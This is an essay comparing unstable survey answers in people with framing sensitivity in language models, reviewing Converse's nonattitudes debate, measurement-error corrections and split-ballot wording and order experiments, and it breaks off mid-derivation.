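# Unstable survey answers in people and in language models, and what they show about belief

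## Survey answers, model answers and the inference to absent belief

Response instability occurs when a respondent answers the same question differently on two occasions, although nothing relevant has changed in between. It is common. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) estimated that, on average across 53 online surveys, 23.0% of people changed their answer to a two-option question about candidates or policies when asked again moments later. Small changes in a question's wording or its place in the questionnaire also change survey results. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may likewise give a different answer when a question is rephrased or its answer options are reordered. Some researchers see this as a reason to doubt that the models believe anything. Whether that doubt is well founded depends in part on what the same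 behaviour shows about people, which public-opinion researchers have debated since the 1960s.

In May 1987, an interviewer for an American survey asked a school teacher about the proper level of government services. He strongly favoured more federal spending, because he said the schools were in crisis and any cut would make things worse. A month later he heard the same question and favoured cuts. He said government had grown too big, and he did not mention the schools. Zaller and Feldman (1987), who report the case in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, think he may not have changed his mind. On their reading, the question brought different things to mind in June.

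Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether Tony Blair is honest and trustworthy and whether Gordon Brown is. The model had to reply with A or B, and a legend above each question gave the meaning of each letter. When A stood for yes, reversing the order of the questions moved the model's two probabilities of "yes" by a total of 156 percentage points, out of a possible 200. Each probability must therefore have moved by at least 56 points, which is enough to turn a likely yes into a likely no or the reverse. When B stood for yes, reversing the same two questions moved the probabilities by a total of less than 5 points.

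Kang tested one model, which is tiny by current standards, and makes no claim about others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that conflicts between answers to differently framed questions were much rarer in the most capable models. The Blair and Brown pair illustrates the phenomenon but does not show how often it happens.

### Four ways to vary a question

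The teacher was asked the same question twice, while the model was given two arrangements of questions and letters. These are different tests, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of variation.

Only repeating the identical question measures response instability proper. The usual measure is the disagreement rate, the share of pairs of answers that differ. If people answered a two-option question by tossing a coin, their two answers would differ half the time, so Jenke and King's 23% is nearly halfway between perfect constancy and coin-tossing. The number of options also affects the rate. According to Zaller and Feldman, only about half the public gives the same answer a few months apart to questions that also offer a middle position and a "don't know".

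A researcher can instead reword the question. A wording effect is a difference in answers between two phrasings that are meant to ask the same question, though they may not actually do so. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares a neutral question, whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, with one that begins "Wouldn't you agree" and offers only the united side. The second version presses the respondent to agree, so someone who gives way is reacting to that pressure. Other rewordings add no such pressure. *How important is family in your life?* and *How much does family matter in your life?* ask almost exactly the same question. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models sometimes gave different spreads of answers depending on whether "God" had a capital letter or whether "organisation"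 was spelled with an s or a z.

Changing only the order of the questions can change people's answers. In September 1997 Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore; the other half got Gore first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when he came first and 60% when he came second. (Kang copied this pair to make the Blair and Brown one.) A natural explanation is that the first politician gives people something to compare the second with.

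The remaining kind of change is to the answer options. A researcher can reverse the list, relabel it, or remove the middle position or the "don't know" option. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that makes several of these changes automatically when it gives a questionnaire to a model. Researchers also use the term "order effect" for the result of reversing the list, so one has to state which order changed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that a small model, told to answer as members of various social groups, shifted towards options that came later in the list.

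Framing sensitivity is the general term for wording and order effects, in people or in models. Some of these effects are easier to excuse than others. A leading question puts pressure on the respondent, and an earlier question gives them a comparison, but swapping A and B adds nothing relevant to the matter. The Blair and Brown result therefore looks much worse for the model than an ordinary wording effect would.

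### How researchers catch people changing their answers

Most of the human evidence comes from two survey designs. One is the panel study, which interviews the same people in several rounds, or waves, and so shows which individuals changed their answers. The teacher's survey was a panel study that reached 457 people by telephone in May and 360 of them again in June. Jenke and King describe a trade-off in this design. A long gap between waves gives people time to forget the question, but also time to learn something that bears on it. A short gap leaves less time to learn, but people are more likely to remember the question. People also drop out between waves, and if those who stay give more stable answers than those who leave, the panel understates instability.

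A split-ballot experiment, such as the Clinton and Gore poll, gives random halves of a sample different versions of a question or the same questions in a different order. Because the halves are random, a difference between them that is too large for sampling error comes from the version or order. The design cannot show how many individuals would have switched, because nobody answers both ways. Clinton's rise from 50% to 57% implies that at least roughly 7 people in 100 would have answered differently in the other order. The true number could be several times that, since switches from yes to no cancel switches from no to yes.

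### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In sampling, the program picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

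Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At a lower temperature *T* it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the tokens that were already more likely. At temperature 0 it picks the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. At temperature 1, two separate runs give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3, since either run could be the one that gives "yes"). At temperature 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.84, and the runs differ about 26% of the time. At temperature 0 they always give the same answer, at least in principle.

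A model's response instability therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter sets, and the teacher has no such setting. Tjuatja and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and compared the spreads. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, and five large models of the time still changed answers when the order of the options was reversed or when the reply had to be a number instead of words. For the main results, Kang read the probabilities of the two permitted letters directly instead of sampling answers. A probability of 0.7 from Kang's method and 35 yeses out of 50 from sampling describe the same state of the model, but neither is equivalent to the response of a person in a telephone survey, who gives one answer and doesn't reveal the odds of giving it,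 if there were any.

Each new conversation with a language model starts with a fresh context, which is the text the model processes when it answers. Unless someone includes earlier material in that text, the model has no memory of having been asked the question before. In Kang's experiment, the first question could influence the second only because the first question and its answer appeared earlier in the same conversation. By using separate conversations, an experimenter can ask a model the same question twice with no memory and no news in between, which a panel study cannot do with people.

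Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the same respondent. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats each conversation session as comparable to an individual person. If that is right, two sessions that disagree are like two people who disagree, not one person who contradicts himself. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates for holding a belief: the underlying model, a single instance of it (the model together with a particular text in its context), and the model while it plays a particular character. They do not claim to settle the choice, but they found that a model's apparent beliefs shift as it writes out its reasoning, so an instance's apparent beliefs can differ from those of the underlying model.

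Many experimenters have the model play a character by using a persona prompt, an instruction about whom to speak for. Kang's prompt was to answer as an average adult American survey respondent would have in a stated year, such as 1997. If the reply expresses any belief, it is a belief about Americans in 1997, so it is little evidence of what the model takes to be true of Clinton.

### Attitudes and beliefs

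An attitude is being for or against something, while a belief is taking something to be true. The teacher's answers concerned an attitude. Most of the human evidence also concerns attitudes, since it comes from questions about policies, parties and candidates.

The difference affects what a changed answer shows. The teacher can want better-funded schools and a smaller government at the same time, and if a question forces him to pick one, his answer will depend on which is more on his mind that day. His wants conflict, but he has not asserted anything false. If someone says on Monday that the country has grown more united since the outbreak, and on Tuesday that it has grown more divided, the two statements cannot both be true of the same period. Mixed feelings explain that change less easily, though the person may have seen evidence for both answers.

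In real questionnaires, it can be unclear whether a question measures a belief about a fact or an attitude. "Is Clinton honest?" is worded as a question about a fact, but many people probably answer it as a question about whether they like him.

Experiments on models, like the surveys they borrow from, mostly ask about values. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey about what people consider important. The family question above also comes from that survey. Such evidence bears primarily on whether models have stable values, and drawing a conclusion about belief requires a further step. Smolin and Wilder avoid that step by asking questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.

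### The inference

Stated in premises, the argument from unstable answers runs as follows.

1. Whoever believes something gives the same answer to equivalent questions about it.
2. Language models do not give the same answer to equivalent questions.
3. So language models do not believe what their answers state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but few researchers state the argument so bluntly. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) comes close to the first premise. It holds that a model's answers should not differ drastically when a question is changed without altering its meaning, and that if they do, one may ask whether the model answers from any inner "belief". Raising that doubt is weaker than asserting line 3.

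Line 3 is in turn weaker than the claim that models believe nothing. A model that gives unstable answers about Gordon Brown may give stable ones about the boiling point of water, so the argument has to be made separately for each subject.

The plausibility of the first premise depends largely on how strictly one reads "the same answer". Smolin and Wilder start from a philosophical view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. A respondent whose answers change with every framing is hard to predict in this way, so the view gives the premise some support. But predicting actions well enough doesn't require predicting every answer. Smolin and Wilder also treat belief as a matter of degree, and someone who thinks a claim is about as likely as not could answer yes today and no tomorrow without changing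 his belief. They add that people show the same inconsistencies as models.

This last point is a problem for the argument. If we replace "language models" with "people" in the second premise, and "belief" with "attitude" throughout, the same steps lead to the conclusion that the teacher has no attitude toward government spending. Survey researchers disagree about whether that conclusion is absurd. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that much instability comes from people who have no attitude and give the interviewer an answer picked more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people have stable attitudes, but vague questions measure them with a great deal of error. Zaller and Feldman hold that people form an answer when asked, from whichever considerations happen to be on their minds. Jenke and King trace a large part of the instability to randomness in choosing itself, which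 remains even when people know which option is likelier to be better for them. An unstable answer is a sign of a missing attitude only on Converse's account.

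## Panel studies: nonattitudes or measurement error?

Converse's evidence came from a panel study. The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed a national sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and each time asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the same eight statements about public policy. One, the power and housing item, was that the government "should leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". The others concerned jobs, aid to schools, school desegregation, fair treatment for Black Americans, and three matters of foreign policy.

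*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reports that on a typical item, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse thought this ruled out the kinder view that ordinary people have firm political opinions but combine them in personal ways that no ideology predicts. Firm opinions should have stayed the same from one interview to the next.

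Researchers usually report stability as a correlation, which is 1 if people's positions in two successive waves match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. (For a two-option question that splits the public evenly, a disagreement rate of 35% is a correlation of 0.30.) *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the dispute, puts the two-year correlations on the policy items at 0.3 to 0.5. Party loyalty was far more stable. The steadiest policy answers were on school desegregation, and the least steady were on power and housing. Converse thought this was because most people have feelings about Black Americans and about jobs, while hardly anyone thinks about who should run the power stations until an interviewer asks.

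### Answers that changed without drifting

Converse rejected the obvious explanation, that people had changed their minds, for two reasons. First, the overall percentages on each side hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to almost exactly offset changes in the other. Second, the correlation between answers in 1956 and 1960 was about as high as the correlation between answers in 1956 and 1958. If opinions were drifting, the four-year correlation should have been lower, because opinions would drift further in four years than in two. For example, if people reported their opinions perfectly and the two-year correlation was 0.4, the four-year correlation should be about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, provided that changes in the second interval did not depend on those in the first.

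Converse could think of only two simple patterns of change that would keep the correlations flat. In one, some people deliberately switch sides every two years, which he dismissed as nonsense. In the other, his "black and white" model, part of the public has a fixed opinion and always reports it, and everyone else has no opinion and answers at random each time. The correlations stay flat in this model because the first group's answers never change, and the second group's 1956 answers are as unrelated to their 1960 answers as to their 1958 answers.

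He then tested the model. Under the model, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 belongs to the random group, so their answers in 1958 should be unrelated to their answers in 1960. Those who kept to one side are a mixture of the fixed group and people who happened to give the same random answer twice. Their correlation should be below 1, by an amount that depends on how many of them answered at random. For the power and housing item, Converse predicted correlations of 0.00 for those who switched and 0.47 for the rest, and he found 0.004 and 0.49.

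The other seven items did not fit as well. Converse gives a pair of values, 0.07 and 0.35, as an example of the misfit, and he doubted that any of the seven would pass a significance test. He attributed the difference to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. He had also picked the power and housing item for his first test because it seemed most likely to fit. It was the most ideological of the eight, it had the least stable answers, and little happened in those years that would have changed an informed person's view. The case for a random group on the other issues is therefore an extrapolation from the most favourable item, and Converse acknowledged that no mathematical test could settle it.

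Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. For each item, he counted the people with stable answers as its "issue public". The smallest issue public, for power and housing, contained less than 20% of the electorate, and none contained a clear majority. Membership of one was only a weak guide to membership of another, so a person might have firm views on race policy and none on foreign aid. Converse therefore thought that most people have political attitudes, but only on a few issues.

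Converse returned to the subject in 1970 in *Attitudes and Non-Attitudes*. His writings don't make clear how little belief must lie behind an answer for it to count as a nonattitude. Smith collects his descriptions, which range from "no belief at all" to "hastily fabricated" judgements, and points out that these are different conditions. Someone who has no idea what the question refers to is guessing, whereas someone who has never considered the matter, but understands the question and reacts to it sincerely, is expressing an opinion formed on the spot. Smith suspects that dividing people into a fixed and a random group hides a continuum.

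Other evidence suggests that people offer opinions on matters they know little about. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, although 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time and another 8% wrongly thought it was. This makes it more plausible that some survey answers have little thought behind them and go undetected, though people can care about balancing the budget without knowing whether it is currently balanced.

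### The case against the questions

Converse's critics in the 1970s mostly agreed with him that few people had changed their minds, but they disagreed with him about why people's answers had changed. They thought people might have stable attitudes that their answers reported poorly.

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, reanalysed the same panel. They treated a person's answer on a given day as a sample from the answers that person might have given, much as a survey samples a population. The answers of someone with a real attitude would then vary around it from one interview to the next. They rejected the view that only 20 to 30% of Americans have true attitudes on public policy, and concluded that earlier work had severely underestimated the number. Smith thinks they assumed too much, because if one starts by assuming a stable attitude beneath the varying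 answers, any amount of variation will look like noise around it. Converse (1974) replied to them in *Comment*. According to Smith, he said in part that he had interviewed people who let him know, sometimes outright, that they were answering only to be polite or to avoid seeming ignorant.

In his 1975 reply, based on the same panel, Achen blamed the questions more directly. Measurement error, he wrote in a sentence Smith quotes, "is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". The power and housing item illustrates the problem. It covers two industries, adds "things like", and doesn't specify what leaving them to businessmen would involve. A person with a settled view could think of public housing when answering in 1956 and of electricity prices in 1958. After correcting the correlations for measurement error, Achen found widespread stability.

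The correction works as follows. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that reflects stable differences between respondents and not error. Write *R* for the reliability and assume that it is the same in all three waves. Write *s*₁₂ for the correlation between people's real positions in waves 1 and 2, and *s*₂₃ for the correlation between waves 2 and 3. Error weakens every observed correlation by the factor *R*, so

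- *r*₁₂ = *R* × *s*₁₂
- *r*₂₃ = *R* × *s*₂₃
- *r*₁₃ = *R* × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

where the last line assumes that real change in the second interval does not depend on real change in the first. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third removes both unknown correlations:

*R* = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

David Heise published this method in 1969. If real opinions drift and people report them perfectly, *r*₁₃ equals *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ and the reliability is 1. If all three correlations are 0.40, the reliability is 0.40 and the real positions did not move. On this arithmetic, unreliable questions produce the flat correlations that led Converse to propose a random group.

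Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, applied Heise's method and a variant that assumes an equal amount of error in each wave instead of equal reliability. The variant gave an average correlation of 0.84 between people's real positions in 1956 and 1960. This estimate would be lower if answers were especially unreliable in 1958, when there was no presidential campaign to keep people's minds on politics. Erikson checked this by predicting each year's answers from age, race, religion, education, occupation and region. Of the three years, the predictions were best for 1958, which suggests that the 1958 answers were, if anything, the most reliable.

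He also examined people who had changed sides on two different issues. If their answers on both issues were random, the two sets should be unrelated. For the five pairs of issues most closely related among people with consistent answers, the switchers' answers were related in the same direction, but the average was about 0.32, compared with above 0.90 for the consistent respondents. Each group of switchers had only 30 to 60 people. Still, this is better evidence against a purely random group than the corrected correlations are, because it shows some content in the answers of people whose answers Converse counted as having none. Erikson rejected the black and white model, at least if taken literally.

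The corrected correlation of 0.84 shows that people's odds of answering one way or the other stayed much the same over four years. It doesn't show whether there was an attitude behind those odds. In this branch of statistics, a person's "true" position is the average of the answers he would give over many repetitions under the same conditions, so even someone who answers by tossing a coin has one. Erikson notes this too. In his reconstruction of Converse's model, members of the random group on power and housing take the "pro" side with a probability of 0.586. That can count as their true position, so "nonattitude" is strictly speaking a misnomer. If Converse's model were exactly right, nobody's odds would ever change, and the corrected correlation would be 1 even though some people were answering at random.

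### What three waves cannot distinguish

Two hypothetical publics, each split evenly on a yes-or-no question, show the difficulty precisely.

In the split public, 40% of people have a fixed opinion and 60% toss a coin in every wave. Between any two waves, 30% of people change their answer, because half of the coin-tossers do, and the correlation between the two waves' answers is 0.40.

In the error-prone public, everyone has a fixed attitude but an 18.4% chance of misreporting it in each wave. Two answers from the same person differ if exactly one is a misreport, which happens 2 × 0.184 × 0.816 = 30% of the time. The correlation between any two waves is again 0.40, and the formula gives both publics a reliability of 0.40.

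The two publics match in how often each possible sequence of three answers occurs, as well as in their correlations. In both, 27.5% of people answer yes three times, 27.5% answer no three times, and each of the six mixed sequences accounts for 7.5%. No statistic computed from three waves could distinguish the two publics, however large the sample, but the frequencies differ once a fourth wave is added.

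| Answers from one person | Split public | Error-prone public |
|---|---|---|
| Three waves: all the same | 55% | 55% |
| Three waves: one differs | 45% | 45% |
| Four waves: all the same | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Four waves: one differs | 30% | 42% |
| Four waves: two of each | 22.5% | 13.5% |

The reason is that in the split public the same people do all the changing. Coin-tossers often give two of each answer, while the fixed group never changes its answers. In the error-prone public everyone makes an occasional error, so a single odd answer among four is common. Establishing the 3-point difference in the first four-wave row would take a large panel, but a few hundred people should be enough to show the 12-point difference in the row below.

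Converse's test does not distinguish the error-prone public from the split public. In both, people who switch answers between waves 1 and 2 show a correlation of exactly zero between waves 2 and 3, and those who do not switch show a correlation of 0.57. The zero is guaranteed whenever each person has fixed odds of giving each answer and each answer is independent of the last, whatever those odds are. Such a person is as likely to answer yes then no as no then yes, so the order of the two answers does not help predict the next one. Converse's 0.004 is therefore good evidence that opinions on power and housing did not really change between 1956 and 1960, but it is not evidence that anyone lacked an opinion.

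Converse knew that other models might fit. In a note, he considered people who find the question meaningful but are so evenly torn that their chance of agreeing is 50%. He thought it absurd that a question should leave one class of people certain and everyone else perfectly torn, with nobody at 60 or 80%. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the error-prone public, where everyone is at about 82% on one side or the other. That public produces the same three-wave data as a mix of certain and evenly torn people.

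Feldman (1990), in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, argued that the dispute had lasted more than twenty years partly because panels had too few waves. Three waves give three correlations, from which Heise's method estimates three unknowns (one reliability and two correlations between real positions), so the model will fit almost any data. Five waves give ten correlations and, on the same assumptions, only five unknowns, so the model can fail to fit. Using a five-wave panel, Feldman found evidence consistent with both interpretations, concluded that neither was adequate, and proposed a third. By then he and Zaller had begun to develop their account of answers built from considerations.

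Later work with four waves tended to support Converse. In two 2001 studies, Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi grouped respondents by how they changed their answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, describe the results as more consistent with Converse and with Zaller than with measurement error. Neither simple model has to be correct. If some people misreport rarely and others often, the four-wave figures will fall between the two columns of the table.

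### Averaging many questions

Averaging many questions from the same interview can reduce measurement error without the expense of more survey waves. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008. If each answer is an attitude plus random error, the errors should largely cancel in an average of twenty or more answers, so the average should be much more stable than any single answer. They found that it was, and concluded that most people have stable preferences, at least within broad areas such as economic policy.

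Freeder and colleagues reproduce the effect. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between people's first and last answers rose from 0.43 for single economic questions to 0.61 for the average of four. But they object to the interpretation, because averaging reduces random noise whatever its source. An answer might vary because the question is vague, because different considerations come to mind, or because the respondent knows nothing about the issue, and the higher correlation doesn't show which of these was at work.

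Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the public gives the liberal answer to any economic question with probability 0.6, and the other half with probability 0.4. Nobody in this public has a settled view on any issue. If a researcher asks everyone the same question twice, each person's two answers agree 52% of the time on average, and the correlation across the public is 0.04. If the researcher asks 25 such questions twice and averages each person's answers in each round, the correlation between the two averages is 0.51. The averages reveal a slight lean to the left or right, which is real and lasting. But it would be odd to conclude that these people have an attitude to a specific issue such as public housing.

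The same caution applies to studies that look for a single belief behind a language model's varied answers. A stable average over many questions is evidence of something stable, but that may not be the belief expressed in a given answer.

### Whose answers are stable

A better test is to compare respondents by how much they know and care about the issues. If the questions cause the instability, informed people's answers should be about as unstable as uninformed people's, whereas if many respondents lack attitudes, instability should be concentrated among those who know or care least.

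Converse had tried two comparisons of this kind. The weaker one compared the public with political elites, in this case candidates for Congress in 1958. The candidates' answers to different questions correlated much more strongly than the public's. The average correlation between pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. He also estimated that 18 in 20 congressmen would take the same side after two years, compared with 13 in 20 citizens. Nobody had interviewed the candidates repeatedly, so he based this estimate on how closely answers to the survey items matched votes in Congress.

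The two groups also answered different questions. Citizens heard the statement that the government in Washington should see to it that everybody who wants work can find a job. Candidates chose between federal programmes such as large public works and leaving economic readjustment to private industry or to state and local government. On military policy, citizens responded to a statement about keeping soldiers overseas, while candidates said whether the military aid programme should grow, shrink or stay as it was. Converse explained that questions simple enough for the general public make sophisticated people uncomfortable. That is a reasonable basis for designing a survey, but it spoils the comparison because the candidates' questions were more specific, and a more specific question may simply be a better one. Converse later wrote that elites had shown high consistency even on the same simple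 items. Smith replied that the American items were often notably different and that there was no American panel of elites.

Smith was right about the 1958 data, but later studies that put identical questions to elites and ordinary citizens also found a difference. Freeder and colleagues report that elites gave much more stable answers in both Converse and Roy Pierce's French study, published in 1986, and Kent Jennings's 1992 study. Because both groups answered the same questions, vague wording alone can't explain the difference.

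Converse also made a comparison within the public. He searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted, then looked at their answers to the matching policy item. The correlations between their answers over time were substantially higher than for the public as a whole and began to approach those for party loyalty. He argued that because the item worked well for people who cared about the subject, it was not simply a bad item.

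Achen found little connection between political sophistication and instability, and Erikson estimated that error was, if anything, slightly larger among more sophisticated respondents. These findings became the critics' main evidence for blaming the instability on the questions. They conflict with Converse's result only if general sophistication is a good guide to whether someone has a view on a particular issue. Erikson recognized this and conceded that people might give reliable answers on the issues that interest them, provided that interest in one issue is unrelated to interest in others and to general sophistication. That condition is close to Converse's own picture of separate issue publics.

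Freeder and colleagues tried to close the gap with a more specific measure. Converse had written about knowing "what goes with what", meaning which policy positions belong together on the left and which on the right. Freeder and colleagues used panels from the United States and Britain that had asked respondents to place themselves and the parties or candidates on each policy scale. Most of the questions were about economic policy. They counted a respondent as having this knowledge on an issue only if he placed the more left-wing party or candidate to the left of the other in both waves.

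In the American panel from 1972 to 1976, general political knowledge made little difference to how stable people's answers were. The correlation between waves on a four-question economic scale was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable fifth. It varied much more with knowledge of the candidates' positions, from 0.36 among people who placed the candidates correctly on none of the four issues to 0.88 among those who placed them correctly on all four. Across all the four-question scales in the study, the averages for these two groups were 0.34 and 0.82. Adding more questions to the scale hardly raised the correlation among people who could not place the parties, although it should have if they had stable attitudes that each question measured badly.

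This could mislead because people who know where the parties stand also hold more extreme views, and a wider spread of real positions raises a correlation even if the errors are just as large. Erikson had made the same point about sophistication. Freeder and colleagues therefore also counted how often people stayed on the same side of an issue and how far their answers moved, and the pattern held. Careless respondents might also misplace the parties and change their own answers, so the researchers compared each person's answers across issues, which removes the effect of any fixed trait such as carelessness or age. Knowing where the parties stood on an issue still raised the chance of staying on the same side by about 12 percentage points.

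Freeder and colleagues also found that, among people who knew the parties' positions, stability was largely confined to those who agreed with their own party in the first wave. On most issues, the views of those who disagreed with it fluctuated wildly. Freeder and colleagues take this as a sign that many voters adopt their party's positions, and as evidence against measurement error. This evidence is weaker than their previous finding, because measurement error would produce some of the same pattern. Suppose 90% of a party's informed supporters really share its position and everyone misreports 15% of the time. About three in five of those who appear to disagree in the first wave will have misreported, and most of them will appear to return to the party in the next wave without having changed their minds. The comparison between people who do and do not know the parties' positions is not open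 to this objection in the same way, because it does not sort people by the answer whose stability is being measured.

Combining the two findings, Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a typical policy issue, not far from the 20 to 30% that Pierce and Rose had rejected. If people's views don't have to agree with their party's, the estimate is 25 to 50%, and for Britain it is 40 to 60%. The others aren't necessarily answering at random. The correlation among the least informed is low, at 0.34, but it would be zero if they were all answering at random. On abortion and on busing to desegregate schools, even people who could not place the parties had moderately stable opinions.

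On balance, the evidence goes against the view that the questions are mainly to blame, and also against the view that a distinct group of people answers literally at random. The remaining dispute is partly about words. A vague question is vaguer to someone who knows little about the subject, so error can depend on both the question and the respondent. Achen's side could call the result measurement error and Converse's side could call it a nonattitude, even if they agreed about what the respondent would say next time.

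### What a panel shows about one respondent

All of these results concern groups. In the split public described above, 55 people in 100 give the same answer three times, and 15 of those 55 are coin-tossers who are consistent by luck. Even among people who give four identical answers, about one in six is a coin-tosser. Converse accepted that he could estimate how many random answerers remained among the consistent ones but could not identify them.

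Changed answers are just as hard to interpret. Someone who answers yes, yes and no certainly has no attitude if he belongs to the split public, but certainly has one if he belongs to the error-prone public, where the chance that it is "yes" is about 82%. He may also have had a real attitude and changed his mind before the third interview. His answers fit all three explanations, and the rest of the panel can at best help us estimate how common each one is. Asking again within minutes, as Jenke and King did, makes a change of mind less likely, but the other two explanations remain possible.

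Asking a respondent the identical question more times would reveal his chance of agreeing. If it were near 50%, he might be indifferent, ignorant of the subject, or torn about something he cared about a great deal. Converse thought that rewording could separate these cases. If the statement became a little easier to agree with, a torn person should agree more often, while a person with no opinion should keep answering at random under any wording that made political sense. Converse expected most of his random group to keep answering at random, but he had no reworded version of the power and housing item to test this.

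## Split-ballot experiments on wording, order and invented issues

Converse's test requires putting two versions of a statement to comparable people, as a split-ballot experiment does. The best-known pair of wordings predates Converse's panel and comes from an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941. Some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts that 75% of those asked the "allow" question were against the speeches, compared with 54% of those asked the "forbid" question, even though not allowing a speech and forbidding it look like the same policy.

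Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry when they repeated the experiment in the 1970s. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports a rerun from December 1983 in which 37% of Americans would not allow the speeches and 19% would forbid them. The public had become far more tolerant since Rugg's time, but the gap between the wordings had hardly changed. A pollster who used the same question both times would have recorded a fall of more than 30 points in opposition to the speeches, while one who switched from "forbid" to "allow" would have recorded a fall of 17. Researchers have since tried such pairs of questions on language models.

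### What a split ballot leaves open

In the 1983 rerun, about 250 people answered each version, so chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points but would very rarely produce one of 19. Because the sample was split at random, we can be confident that the two questions would have produced different totals across the American public.

The same gap is consistent with different numbers of people contradicting themselves, because it equals the share who would say no to both questions minus the share who would say yes to both. If everyone who would forbid the speeches would also refuse to allow them, then 19% of the public would switch sides with the wording. If none of them would refuse, the figure is 37% plus 19%, or 56%. The percentages alone fit both extremes equally well. We reject the upper one because we know what the words mean, and it would be absurd for every supporter of a ban to also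 say that the speeches should be allowed.

In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith divided respondents by their other answers to look for opposite shifts that cancel out in the totals. In one American survey, asking first about alienation (for example, whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer) generally lowered people's confidence in major companies. Confidence fell most, by 23 points, among people who agreed with three of the six alienation statements, but it rose from 40% to 52% among those who agreed with none. Smith concludes that question order affects more people than the totals suggest. That must be true if the rise is real, but only 108 people agreed with none of the statements, and a rise of this size could easily be chance.

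In two experiments, Krosnick and Schuman asked the same people different versions of a question in interviews months apart. This design shows who changed sides but not which of them did so because of the wording, since some would have changed sides even if they had heard the same question again.

### The order of the questions

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported the classic experiment on question order in 1950. Americans were asked whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. When the question about communist reporters came first, 36% would let them in. When it came second, 73% would. Support for letting American reporters into Russia was 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second.

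Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment about thirty years later and found smaller effects in the same directions. Smith prints enough of their data to show how each person combined the two answers. (His column headings for this experiment contradict his text, and the table below follows the text.)

| Answers to the two questions | Communist reporters asked about first (174 people) | American reporters asked about first (170 people) |
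|---|---|---|
| Allow both | 57% | 74% |
| Refuse both | 33% | 14% |
| Allow only the Americans | 9% | 9% |
| Allow only the communists | 1% | 3% |

In both orders, about nine people in ten treated the two countries alike. The order mostly affected whether they favoured admitting both countries' reporters or neither. Someone who has just refused to admit communist reporters can hardly demand that Russia admit American ones, and it is awkward to refuse the communists after making that demand. Smith classes this as the effect of a norm of fair dealing between countries. A person could firmly oppose communism and firmly believe in fair play, yet answer differently in the two orders because his first answer commits him before he notices the conflict.

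The table also shows a pattern that Wang, Solloway and colleagues found in 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments (*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*). The probability that a person says yes to one question and no to the other is about the same in both orders, even when the order changes the totals for each question. For the questions about reporters, it is 10% in one order and 12% in the other, which is well within sampling error. For the 1997 Clinton and Gore poll, Kang gives 22.1% when Clinton came first and 22.5% when Gore did, although the order changed Clinton's rating by 7 points and Gore's by 8.

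Wang and colleagues derived the prediction from quantum probability theory, the mathematics physicists use when measuring one quantity disturbs another. In their survey model, answering a question changes the state of mind in which the person meets the next one. The prediction's success is impressive because the model had no numbers that could be adjusted to make it fit. Wang told Inside Science that people put together their opinions about complex issues to suit the situation, rather than having them hard-wired.

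The regularity does not establish that account, because Kang proves that quite ordinary behaviour can produce it too. Suppose that with probability *r* a person simply repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Write *a* and *b* for the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first. The two answers can differ only if the person does not repeat, so the probability that they differ is

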